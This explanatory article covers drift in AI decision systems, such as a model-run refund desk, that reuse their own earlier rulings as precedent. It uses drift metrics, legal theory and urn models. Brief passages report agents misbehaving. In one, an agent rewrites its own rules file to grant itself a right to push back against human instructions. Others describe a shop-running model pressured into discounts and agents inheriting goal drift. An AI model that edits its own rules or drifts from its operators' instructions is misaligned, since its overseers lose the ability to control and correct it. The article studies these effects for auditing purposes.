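# Drift in AI systems that treat their own earlier decisions as precedent

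## How an AI system comes to use its own earlier decisions

Companies that handle refunds, warranties or insurance claims usually keep a written policy and a record of past decisions. A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make these decisions. For example, a holiday-rental site might use a model to handle refund requests. The model reads the policy and the facts of each request, then approves or denies it. Software files the request with the decision, and when a similar request comes in, the model sees the earlier decision alongside the policy. After a few months, the file holds thousands of decisions, nearly all made by the model.

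*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that such a desk might get. A guest has rented an apartment for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports this on the first day, with a video. The host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy, paraphrased from Airbnb's, grants a refund if an advertised amenity does not work, but not for a minor inconvenience. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model from China, decided the request six times without seeing any past cases and approved it three times. The request is therefore a close call, meaning a case that the system decides both ways when asked repeatedly without precedents.

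Suppose the desk happens to approve. The approval goes into the file, and next week a guest writes in about a lukewarm shower. If the filed approval leads the model to approve again, the file will hold two approvals when the next request arrives. A denial on the first day could have started a run of denials instead. Such runs might die out, or they might add up to drift, a sustained change in how the desk rules on the same cases, caused by its own earlier rulings.

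### Following a precedent and repeating a good reason

Legal scholars have worked out most carefully what it means to follow an earlier decision. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, gives the example of boiling an egg. Six minutes produces the hardness he likes, so he boils the next egg for six minutes too. He does so because six minutes is the right time, which he learned from the first egg. A judge who reads another state's ruling, finds the argument convincing and decides the same way is reasoning like this too. A judge follows precedent in the strict sense when he still thinks the earlier ruling is wrong but follows it anyway, because of which court made it or because his own court made it earlier. People seldom treat their private choices this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* observes that individuals who doubt a past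 decision simply reopen it, whereas institutions often let it constrain them regardless.

An old case in the refund desk's file can influence the model in two ways. The case might include the observation that a small tank leaves a family of four without evening showers, and the model may find that as good a reason now as it was then. Or the word "approved" alone may influence the model. Only the second kind of influence makes the old case a precedent, meaning an earlier ruling that influences a later one because it is an earlier ruling, whatever its merits.

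Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, quotes Schauer's proposed test of whether precedent changes judges' decisions, which is to count how often a justice who would have decided one way held otherwise solely because of the precedent. Nobody can observe what a justice would have decided without the precedent, but researchers can easily run the same case through a model again and change only the record. Yao and colleagues did this by showing the hot-water request next to three near-copies whose facts called for denial, including one in which the shower head sprays a little to one side. With DENY recorded on all three, DeepSeek approved the request in none of six decisions. With APPROVE recorded on them, it approved the request in all six. The facts were the same both times, so the recorded outcomes must account for the change, though this is a single request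 picked as an illustration.

It is harder to say why an earlier label influences the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made give good reason to think it correct, and practical authority if it settles the matter simply by having been made. A language model has made no commitment to follow the labels in its file, so when it follows one, it may well be using the label as evidence of how the company reads "minor inconvenience". That would be reasonable if an experienced manager had made the ruling, but much less so if the same model had made it earlier, under the same policy, on a case it could as easily have decided the other way. Such a ruling adds almost nothing to the policy, yet it looks exactly like a manager's ruling in the file.

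### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

The practice is older than language models. Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI in which a system solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994) gave the field its standard description in *Case-Based Reasoning*. In one of their examples, which resembles the refund desk, a financial consultant with a difficult credit decision recalls a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan.

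*Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes a cycle of four steps. First, the system retrieves the most similar case or cases from its store of past cases. In the simplest versions, a similarity measure gives every stored case a number between 0 and 1, and the system takes the few that score highest. Second, the system reuses the old solution, adjusting it where the two cases differ. The third step is revision, in which the system tries the proposed solution in the real world or a teacher evaluates it, and a failed solution gets repaired. Last, the system retains whatever seems useful for later problems.

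Retention makes the output of one round part of the input to the next. Aamodt and Plaza stress that a new experience becomes available for future problems immediately. A desk that skipped this step could consult the same thousand old cases for years without its earlier rulings ever affecting its later ones.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, wrote the cycle down for a system built on a language model. In their notation, *s* is the new problem, *M* the store, *c* a stored case and *a* the action, here the ruling:

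$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

The term μ is the chance that retrieval picks case *c*, and *p* is the chance that the model gives ruling *a* after seeing it. Summing over the store gives the overall chance of that ruling. Afterwards the store grows by the new problem, the action and a score *r* for how it turned out:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(s_t, a_t, r_t)\}$$

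An example with invented figures illustrates the loop. The store holds ten hot-water cases, seven of them approvals, and retrieval picks one at random. The model approves 60% of the time after seeing an approval and 40% after seeing a denial, so the next guest's chance of approval is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. If the model approves, the store holds eight approvals out of eleven, and the following guest's chance rises to about 54.5%. If it denies, the chance falls to about 52.7%. These changes are small, and nothing so far shows whether they accumulate.

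Zhou and colleagues tested their system on benchmark questions, which have right answers, so the score *r* can separate successes from failures in the store. A refund desk rarely has a right answer to score against. For example, no one confirms afterwards that ten minutes of hot water was only a minor inconvenience. Guests who are refused a refund are also more likely to complain than guests who receive one, so what correction there is may come mostly from those who were refused. Where the revise step is weak, the desk retains its guesses along with its sound rulings.

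### Context and weights

Language models read and write text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. *You don't need long context* (2026) defines a model's input context as the full sequence of tokens available to it when it produces an output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. At the refund desk, the context contains the instructions, the policy, the new request and any old cases the search software has copied in, a step engineers call retrieval.

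A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a context into a reply. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines inference, the everyday running of a model, as generating text without updating these weights. If a model approves a refund on Monday, its weights therefore hold no record of that decision on Tuesday. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this statelessness in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in AI systems, and treat it as the main reason to build memory. An earlier decision can affect a later one only if something puts it back into the context or changes the weights.

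Changing the weights takes further training. In fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on chosen examples, such as several thousand refund requests with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks the answers.

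### Three channels

The simplest way for an AI system to use its earlier decisions is to look up stored cases. The system saves each request with its decision. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the few most similar cases, and the model reads them mostly unchanged.

Agent memory involves more rewriting than stored cases do. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task over many steps, usually with tools such as search or email. Luo and colleagues describe its next action as depending on its instructions, what it currently observes and what it retrieves from memory. That memory may hold raw records, critiques of those records, or general rules drawn from many of them. After forty hot-water requests, an agent at the refund desk might write itself a note to approve any such complaint that arrives on the first day. It would then judge later requests by the note, without seeing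 the forty cases or how many of them were close calls. The boundary between agent memory and stored cases is not sharp, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) counts lightly processed past cases as one form of agent memory.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides a limited example of this. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, keeping notes because the full history of the business would have overflowed its context window. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it then let many other customers lower their quoted prices based on those discounts. This is weak evidence that the model treated its earlier decisions as precedent, because customers pressed it for discounts, it was generally too willing to please, and Anthropic ran no comparison shop without the notes. The model also didn't consistently stick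 to its own decisions. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Many systems retrieve text without reusing their own earlier decisions. For example, the agent in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) searches thirteen Canadian and Quebec legal instruments, but it records nothing from one case to the next and judges each text on its own.

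Training a model on its own answers changes its weights. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers have a model generate answers, select the ones that score well and train the model on those. Self-consistency training uses no outside answer key and rewards whichever answer most of the model's own samples give. If the desk's model decides the hot-water request sixteen times and approves it nine times, the training rewards approval. This leaves the model with a tendency toward its past answers, which can affect requests that a search would not have matched with the original. Because the tendency is in the weights, there is no stored case to read or delete.

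### Why designers want precedents

The obvious reason to show a model its earlier decisions is to help it treat like cases alike. Two guests who each had the same ten minutes of hot water should get the same answer, and a model that approves such refunds half the time won't reliably do that without help. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that the principle is nearly empty until someone specifies what makes cases alike. At the refund desk, the retrieval software determines which cases count as alike, whether or not anyone has examined how, and a search that matches on wording may well group a complaint about a cold shower with one about a broken hot tub.

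The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also objects that equality gives no reason to repeat a mistake. If the desk wrongly refunded one guest, that guest was lucky, and the next has no claim to the same treatment. The argument from equality does have force when more than one outcome was acceptable to begin with. Precedent is therefore best justified in close calls, where the written policy is also least useful for checking a ruling.

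Cases that the written rules don't directly decide may be common at the edges of a policy. Yao and colleagues had three annotators judge 40 of their close calls from the written rules alone, and the policy did not directly decide the answer in 35 of those cases. Old rulings can clarify what "minor" means with less work than having a committee redraft the text. Yao and colleagues cite Chen and Zhang, whose method, Case Law Grounding, retrieves past decisions and uses them to decide new cases. In most of the communities Chen and Zhang studied, precedents brought decisions closer to the ground truth than high-level rules did.

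Predictability is another reason to follow earlier decisions. Schauer cites Justice Brandeis's view that in most matters settling a question is more important than settling it correctly, because people plan around the answer. This argument only partly applies to a refund desk, because hosts and guests can plan around rulings they know about but not around past cases kept in a private file.

Reusing earlier decisions also saves work. Courts save labour by not reopening every question, and Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument for AI systems, which can adapt by adding to a store of past cases without the expense of retraining the model. In their tests, the store raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those the system had seen before. They also warn that most systems keep adding cases without selecting among them, until the burden of searching the store outweighs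 the benefit of the cases.

### A system's own precedents and other people's

Schauer distinguishes vertical precedent, where a lower court follows a higher one, from horizontal precedent, where a court follows its own earlier decisions. A refund desk can have both. If the desk consults only fifty model rulings written by managers, its precedent is all vertical. It may copy the managers' errors for years, but its own decisions can't change the rulings it consults. Feedback can occur only if the desk also consults its own earlier rulings.

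In Yao and colleagues' main experiments, the researchers wrote the precedent cases and set their labels. The results therefore measure how strongly a recorded ruling influences the next decision, but not how the system makes the hundred decisions after that.

Many practical stores would contain both human and model rulings, with the model's share growing as it adds more. If a desk starts with 500 rulings by human staff and its model adds 50 each working day, the model's rulings will make up half the store after ten working days and nine-tenths after ninety. Retrieval that looks only for similar facts will increasingly draw on the model's rulings, and unless each entry records who decided it, neither the model nor an auditor can tell which ones the staff made.

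## What counts as drift

The word "drift" had a precise meaning for measuring instruments long before anyone applied it to AI. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *instrumental drift* as a continuous or incremental change in an instrument's readings that comes from the instrument itself. A kitchen scale has drifted if it shows 1,000 grams for a steel weight in January and 1,010 grams for the same weight in June. If a bag of flour has absorbed ten grams of moisture, the scale will also show a higher number, but the scale hasn't drifted. The *drift* entry (2001) in Electropedia, a dictionary of electrical terms, adds that the change is generally slow and need not always go in the same direction.

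Human exam markers can drift too. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes rater drift as a change in how markers interpret and use established scoring criteria. One way to check for it is to have current markers rescore essays from an earlier session, a method that Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) examine in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. Because the essays are the same, a lasting difference in scores has to come from the marking.

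A refund desk could drift in this broad sense for many reasons, but drift through precedent is caused by the desk's own earlier rulings. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes something close to it called "goal drift", in which biases that build up in an agent's memory shift its behaviour away from its original instructions.

### A formula for drift

The desk's equivalent of the old essays is a set of probe cases. These are fixed requests that an auditor puts to the desk at intervals, and the desk never stores its answers to them. For each probe case *i*, the auditor estimates how often the desk approves it with the history it has built up by time *t*, and how often the same model approves it with no history. The signed drift is the average difference over all *n* probe cases:

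$$D(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(\text{approve } i \mid \text{history up to } t) - P(\text{approve } i \mid \text{no history})\Big]$$

"No history" means an empty case store for a desk that looks up old cases, and the weights from before that training for a model trained on its own answers. A value of +0.10 means the history has raised approval by ten percentage points on average.

The absolute version drops the sign of each difference before averaging:

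$$A(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|P(\text{approve } i \mid \text{history up to } t) - P(\text{approve } i \mid \text{no history})\Big|$$

Four probe cases with invented figures show why an auditor needs both.

| Probe case | Approval with no history | Approval after three months | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water runs out after ten minutes | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Pool is lukewarm | 40% | 60% | +20 |
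| Wi-Fi drops out every evening | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| Fridge hums loudly | 30% | 10% | −20 |

The signed drift is zero, although the desk now treats all four requests differently. The absolute drift is 25 points. Yao and colleagues found something similar in one experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised the model's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20, but the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

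The absolute version has the opposite weakness, because chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose an auditor puts an evenly balanced request to the desk six times with the history and six times without, and the history has no effect. The two approval rates will still differ by about 23 points on average. With a hundred repetitions on each side, the average difference falls to about 6 points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, handles this with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is noise. An auditor at the refund desk could compare two batches of answers given without history, and count only movement beyond the difference between them.

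A desk that opens with 500 staff rulings in its store may have a D(0) well away from zero before the model has recorded anything. Even a balanced store can have an effect. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found that models' earlier verdicts in a conversation moved their next one toward "no", even when the earlier verdicts were split evenly between "yes" and "no". To isolate the effect of the desk's own rulings, the auditor has to subtract the effect of the staff rulings alone.

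Judging whether the desk has become better or worse requires a fixed reference standard, such as the written policy or a panel's answers to the probe cases. D(t) and A(t) aren't enough, because a higher approval rate may be what the policy calls for. If *r* is the panel's answer to a case, with 1 for approve and 0 for deny, the desk's distance from the standard on that case is |P(approve) − *r*|. The desk has moved away from the standard if its history makes the average distance larger. Precedents can move a desk toward the standard or away from it. When the three recorded decisions matched the human annotators' answer, DeepSeek's agreement with that answer rose by 20.5 points compared with no precedents, and when they contradicted it, agreement fell by 18.6 points.

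Drift also has to be sustained, though it need not be steady. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines an agent's drift against a set of acceptable ways to carry out a task. It notes that an agent that has departed from all of them may behave acceptably for a few steps, even by accident, before departing again. One good month at the refund desk is therefore weak evidence that drift has ended.

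### Changes that resemble drift

Researchers often use "drift" for the effect of a given memory on the next action. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose memory contained a user preference irrelevant to the task, such as a wish to save money. These memories led the agents to choose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. This large one-step influence would become drift in the sense used here if the agent's poor choices were stored in its memory and altered its later choices.

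Random variation is easy to mistake for drift. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the term "baseline behavioural drift" for differences between answers to an identical prompt, which it distinguishes from progressive change over time. Yao and colleagues chose 65 requests as close calls because DeepSeek had approved each in one, two or three of four decisions. Over 34 further decisions on each request, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25% and 75%. An auditor who relied on the first four decisions might have concluded that DeepSeek's handling of the other 41 requests had drifted, although the model, the policy and the facts were unchanged.

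Path dependence means that identical systems end up behaving differently because their cases came in a different order or their early rulings differed. Suppose a hundred identical refund desks start at 50% approval. By luck, half approve their first few hot-water requests and settle at 70%, while the other half deny theirs and settle at 30%. Each desk has moved 20 points, which affects its guests, but the average change across all desks is zero, so the design doesn't make desks more lenient overall. One desk's record therefore isn't enough to tell whether its leniency came from the design or from chance in its first week.

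An average can hide large losses in a small share of cases. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested trading agents that rewrite their own notes and skills, and measured how much of an earlier skill each agent lost while learning unrelated things. With one method, agents lost on average only 0.5 points more on the paper's scale than an agent that never updated itself, but in the worst tenth of cases they lost 5.2 points more.

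Companies that provide language models sometimes update them under an unchanged name, as Kaplan notes, and a new version may approve more refunds for reasons unrelated to the store. The formula removes much of this problem if the auditor runs both halves of the comparison on the same day with the same version. Some of the problem remains because the new version may also follow precedents more closely than the old one, so D(t) could jump overnight even if no new rulings were added to the store.

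The approval rate can also change because the requests change. More complaints about broken heating arrive in January, so a desk's approval rate rises even though its standards stay the same. Testing with fixed probe cases excludes this effect. But the January approvals also enter the store of past decisions, where they can make the desk more generous in spring. Probe cases should still detect that change, because it is drift.

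### Growth or degradation

A refund desk that behaves differently after a year may simply have learned something. *Agent Drift* (2026) counts any strategy absent from an agent's first interactions as behavioural drift. Its example is a compliance agent that develops a bad habit of keeping intermediate results in the chat history, which clutters its context. But a refund desk that learned to check the date on a guest's video would also meet the definition.

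*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent that could edit the file containing its rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of those changes. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" from its description and gave itself the right to push back against human instructions. The agent then wrote, "Is that growth or drift? I genuinely do not know." Comparing the first and last versions of the file shows only that the rules changed, not whether the change was drift. To judge that, someone has to specify what the rules were supposed to achieve, and the obvious candidate is the operator who wrote the first version.

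Sometimes a system fails by staying the same. Lin and colleagues let their agents learn a pattern in the market over three episodes and then reversed it. A good agent should have changed its behaviour, but none of the methods they tested did so reliably. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives a similar example from law, *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, in which the US Supreme Court moved from a "clear and present danger" test for punishing speech to one of "imminent lawless action". The article argues that a model reasoning from precedent would need to account for how the law changes and when it should.

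If a company rewrites its refund policy, the reference standard has to change on the same date, and the auditor should run the no-history comparison with the new text. A desk might still apply the old 72-hour reporting limit after the company has cut it to 24 hours. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" for cases like this, where an agent acts on an outdated fact although the current one is in its context. The agent has failed to keep up with the standard, which can happen without any precedents.

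The standard for judging drift must not change along with the desk's decisions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, warn that when the evaluator changes as well as the agent, a higher score may reflect a changed criterion rather than safer behaviour. They recommend recording the versions of both and using fixed probes. A manager who judged this month's refunds by how well they matched last month's would give a drifting desk high marks. The field has no agreed way to tell safe improvement from dangerous drift, as *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) observes, so anyone who claims drift has to specify the standard they are using.

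### Hard cases

Suppose a panel decided, before the desk opened, that ten minutes of hot water is a minor inconvenience and that requests about it should be denied. The desk approves half of these requests at first and 95% of them after three months. The chance that two guests with the same complaint get the same answer rises from 50% to about 90%, so the desk has become more consistent. But its agreement with the panel falls from 50% to 5%. This is drift, though an audit that measured only consistency would show an improvement.

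Now suppose that the policy leaves the question open and the panel splits evenly. The desk again settles on approval. D(t) for this request is +45 points, but the desk hasn't departed from the policy, because the policy doesn't decide the request. If the split panel were treated as a standard of 50%, the desk would, absurdly, do best by continuing to toss a coin. It makes more sense to count both answers as acceptable and report the change as movement, not error. It still matters whether the new habit spreads to requests that the policy does decide, such as the shower head that sprays slightly to one side.

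In the last case, guests who write fluent English and guests who rely on a translation app both begin with 50% approval on the same facts. A year later the rates are 65% and 35%. If the groups are equally large, the overall approval rate is still 50% and the signed drift is zero. The absolute drift of 15 points shows that approval rates changed, but to find out how, the auditor has to calculate D(t) for each group separately, using probe cases that differ only in how the guest writes.

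Medical researchers call this fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance drift that differs between subpopulations. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict complications after surgery, using operations from 2013 at US veterans' hospitals, and tracked them through 2023. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating the model on the whole population improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap, so a gap can persist while overall accuracy improves. The study doesn't test whether precedents cause such a gap, because the original models never consulted their own predictions.

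### The argument for cumulative drift

The case for expecting drift to build up over time rests on four premises:

1. Earlier rulings change later ones.
2. The changed rulings become precedents in turn.
3. The changes share a direction instead of cancelling out.
4. Nothing pulls the system back strongly enough.

Each premise is plausible for some systems and doubtful for others.

Temkit provides broad support for the first premise. He gave twelve models code, forum comments and meals to judge, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts that mostly went one way. The earlier verdicts moved the next one by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as strong on items about which the model was already uncertain. But Yao and colleagues detected no positive effect of recorded decisions in the largest Claude and GPT models they tested, and GPT-6.1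 Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions in one experiment. A desk that moves away from its own record would tend to correct itself. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most models used as safety judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples when given new context. However, the judges changed their verdicts mostly on unfamiliar material, and a desk most needs its old cases for unusual requests. The first premise therefore seems safe to assume for close calls in many models, but not as a general claim about all models.

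The second premise fails for a desk that doesn't store its own rulings. If the desk does store them, the objection is that the precedents' effect gets diluted. If precedents shift approval by five points, they change a net five rulings in a hundred, and the other 95 enter the store as they would have anyway. To affect later rulings, those five must then be among the few cases that a search retrieves. Some evidence suggests that a model can still pick up faults from a bad record. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but when given the history of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often strayed too and failed to correct course. However, the researchers supplied that history, and it was much more one-sided than five altered rulings in a hundred.

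The third premise looks the weakest at first, because it is not obvious why a desk's mistakes should all lean the same way. Human markers' mistakes often lean in different directions. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' scores was less than one point, on scales between 432 and 582 points wide. Language models may have a more uniform bias. In Temkit's experiments, a run of "no" verdicts had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes" verdicts, which would tilt a desk with an even mix toward denial. Complaints from guests refused a refund would push the other way, so it is hard to predict which way a real desk would lean.

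Small changes can also add up without a common direction, but more slowly. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) models a marker's strictness in each period as its value in the previous period plus a random step. If a desk moved 0.2 points a day, always toward approval, it would be 20 points from where it started after a hundred days. If the steps were the same size but in random directions, it would typically be about 2 points away. Without the third premise, separate desks can still grow apart, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a large or predictable shift.

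The fourth premise faces the most direct evidence against it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the word probabilities of three open models lay from those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, during conversations with a fixed goal. The gap levelled off instead of growing without limit. To estimate where it would settle, they related each change in the gap to its current size:

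$$\Delta D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

In this formula, D<sub>t</sub> is the gap between the two models at turn *t*, not the average change in approval defined earlier. If *b* is negative, large gaps tend to shrink, and the gap settles around −*a*/*b*. For the smallest Llama model tested, reminders of the goal lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6. A refund desk rereads its policy with every request, which may work as a constant reminder.

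This evidence has limits. The conversations were short, only eight turns in one of the two experiments. Noise alone can make *b* negative, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one even when the underlying level is slowly rising. The stronger model also read the same conversation, so the measurement would miss any movement the two models shared. Temkit's finding that 50 earlier verdicts had no more effect than 5 is also reassuring, but he fixed the share of "yes" and "no" verdicts in advance. At a real desk, that share can change with each ruling.

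An approval rate that levels off has still drifted if it settles away from where it started. A desk that once approved half of its hot-water requests and settles at 80% has drifted by 30 percentage points. Whether the policy can bring the rate back down probably depends on the request. The policy's text gives the model a clear reason to deny a refund for a crooked shower head, however many approvals are in the store. On close calls, the text counteracts precedent much less, and a later section works out how strong that counteracting effect must be for the influence of old rulings to fade.

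## When the influence of earlier decisions fades, settles or grows

A small model of the refund desk can show when the influence of old rulings dies out and when it builds up. The model is only an illustration. It assumes that every request is the same close call, that the desk stores every ruling, and that each new ruling depends on the whole store. If *s* is the share of approvals in the store, the chance that the desk approves the next request is:

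$$p(s) = (1-w)\,q + w\,s + b$$

Here *q* is the approval rate without precedents. The feedback weight *w* is how much the chance of approval changes when the precedents go from all denials to all approvals. A desk with a weight of 0 is unaffected by whether its old rulings were approvals or denials. The last term, *b*, is a small constant bias that appears whenever the desk reads precedents, however they are split. Temkit's models had this kind of bias toward "no".

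The ten hot-water cases described earlier fit this formula. The model approved 60% of requests after seeing an approval and 40% after seeing a denial, so *w* is 0.2, *q* is 50% and *b* is zero.

Mathematicians model such processes as an urn of black and white balls. At each step someone adds a ball, whose colour depends on the share of black balls already inside. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews what happens under many rules for choosing the colour. For the refund desk, a black ball is an approval and a white ball is a denial.

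### Where the approval rate settles

A store of *n* cases holds *ns* approvals. The next ruling adds *p*(*s*) approvals on average, so the expected change in the share is:

$$\frac{ns + p(s)}{n+1} - s = \frac{p(s) - s}{n+1}$$

The share tends to rise when the desk approves more often than it did in the past, and to fall when it approves less often. It comes to rest where *p*(*s*) equals *s*. Solving that equation gives the resting point:

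$$s^* = q + \frac{b}{1-w}$$

Suppose the desk approves half of these requests without precedents, and reading precedents adds a bias of two percentage points toward approval. The approval rate settles at 53.3% with a feedback weight of 0.4, at 60% with a weight of 0.8, and at 90% with a weight of 0.95.

The bias grows because it passes through the store repeatedly. Two extra approvals in every hundred rulings eventually raise the store's share of approvals by two points. That raises the approval rate by another 2*w* points, which raises the share again. The total bias is *b* + *wb* + *w*²*b* + …, which equals *b*/(1 − *w*). At a weight of 0.95, the final bias is twenty times the original. Above 0.96, the formula gives a resting point of more than 100%, so the desk moves toward approving every such request.

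### How long an early imbalance lasts

Each new ruling closes, on average, a fraction (1 − *w*)/(*n* + 1) of the distance between the current share and the resting point. The fraction gets smaller as the store grows, because one more case matters less among a thousand than among ten. Multiplying these steps together gives the part of the distance that remains when the store has grown from *n* to *m* cases:

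$$\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{-(1-w)}$$

Without bias, the resting point is *q*, so the effect of an early run of luck fades whenever *w* is below 1. Suppose the desk happens to approve eight of its first ten requests, although its rate without precedents is 50%. By the time the store holds 1,000 cases, about 6% of that 30-point imbalance remains if the weight is 0.4, and the expected share of approvals is 52%. With a weight of 0.8, about 40% of the imbalance remains, and the expected share is 62%.

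The same arithmetic determines how quickly a biased desk reaches its resting point. The table uses the two-point bias again and starts with ten cases, half of them approvals.

| Feedback weight | Resting point | Expected share at 1,000 cases | Growth of the store that halves the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 53.3% | 53.1% | about 3 times |
| 0.8 | 60% | 56% | 32 times |
| 0.95 | 90% | 58% | about a million times |

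The desk with the largest eventual drift is also by far the slowest to drift. Between its 500th and 1,000th case, its share rises by only about one percentage point. The desk has covered only about a fifth of its eventual drift by then, but an auditor who saw such a small rise might conclude that the drift was nearly over. In practice, a company would replace the model or the policy long before the desk came close to 90%.

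*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives a more extreme example. Someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn, puts it back, and adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The share of each colour still tends to one half, which Pemantle says strikes many people as counterintuitive. The rule corresponds to a feedback weight of about 0.998, so the urn must grow by a factor with about 150 digits to halve an imbalance. The limit therefore doesn't help predict the shares during the first million draws.

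The effect of early decisions also changes at a weight of one half. Pemantle reports a theorem by David Freedman on the surplus of balls of one colour over the other. Chance variation outweighs the effect of the first few draws when the weight is below one half, but the early surplus grows faster than chance variation when the weight is above it. The desk that approved eight of its first ten requests began with six more approvals than denials. At 1,000 cases and a weight of 0.4, that head start has grown to about 38, while chance in the later rulings typically moves the surplus by about 55 in either direction. With a weight of 0.8, the head start has grown to about 240, against roughly 140 from chance. Two desks with a weight of 0.8 could therefore look different for years because of their first day's rulings, even though both are slowly returning to 50% approval.

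The same boundary appears in the "elephant random walk", in which each new step repeats or reverses one chosen at random from all the earlier steps. *Elephant Random Walks and their connection to Pólya-type urns* (Baur and Bertoin, 2016) solves this process by translating it into an urn model.

### Copying past rulings in proportion

If *w* is 1 and *b* is zero, the desk approves exactly as often as it has in the past. This is the Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour.

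If the store starts with one approval and one denial, the first guest has an even chance of a refund. The next guest's chance is two in three after an approval and one in three after a denial. After two rulings, the desk is equally likely to have made zero, one or two approvals. The pattern continues, so after a hundred rulings every number of approvals from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Pemantle gives the general result that the share of approvals settles in every run, but at a random value that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

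The average over many such desks stays at one half because the expected change is zero at every step, so there is no directional drift. But the process is path-dependent, and a single desk ends up 25 points away from one half on average.

Early luck has much less effect when the starting store is large. If copying desks open with 250 approvals and 250 denials by staff, each new ruling joins at least 500 others, and about two-thirds of the desks will settle within roughly two points of 50%.

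Pure copying is also fragile, because any lasting difference in which rulings enter the store can make it favour one side. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed software that sends an officer to one of two areas in proportion to the crimes recorded there, where only a visit can produce a new record. If visits uncover crime equally often in both areas, the long-run split is random, as in the Pólya urn. If visits uncover crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the software eventually sends the officer almost always to the second. This outcome is certain but slow to arrive, since the second area's records must grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio between the two areas' records to double, by a theorem in Pemantle's survey. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the effect in Ensign and colleagues' model but did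 not remove it.

A refund desk might have a similar imbalance, because guests who are refused complain more. Suppose staff overturn one denial in ten and delete it from the store, while every approval stays. Franchini gives a formula for a memory that accepts two kinds of item at different rates, which for this desk becomes:

$$\text{share of approvals among new stored cases} = \frac{p}{p + 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

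With a weight of 0.8, an approval rate of 50% without precedents and no bias in the model, the store settles at 62.5% approvals and the desk approves 60% of requests. This ten-percentage-point drift comes entirely from the deletions, each of which may have been a sensible correction.

### Following the majority

Some systems might follow whichever ruling is more common instead of repeating each ruling in proportion to how often it appeared before. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) illustrates the difference with a dataset that has twice as many nurses as doctors. If a model labels a random two-thirds of new examples as nurses, the imbalance stays the same, but if it always gives the likelier answer, the imbalance grows each time its labels are added to the data.

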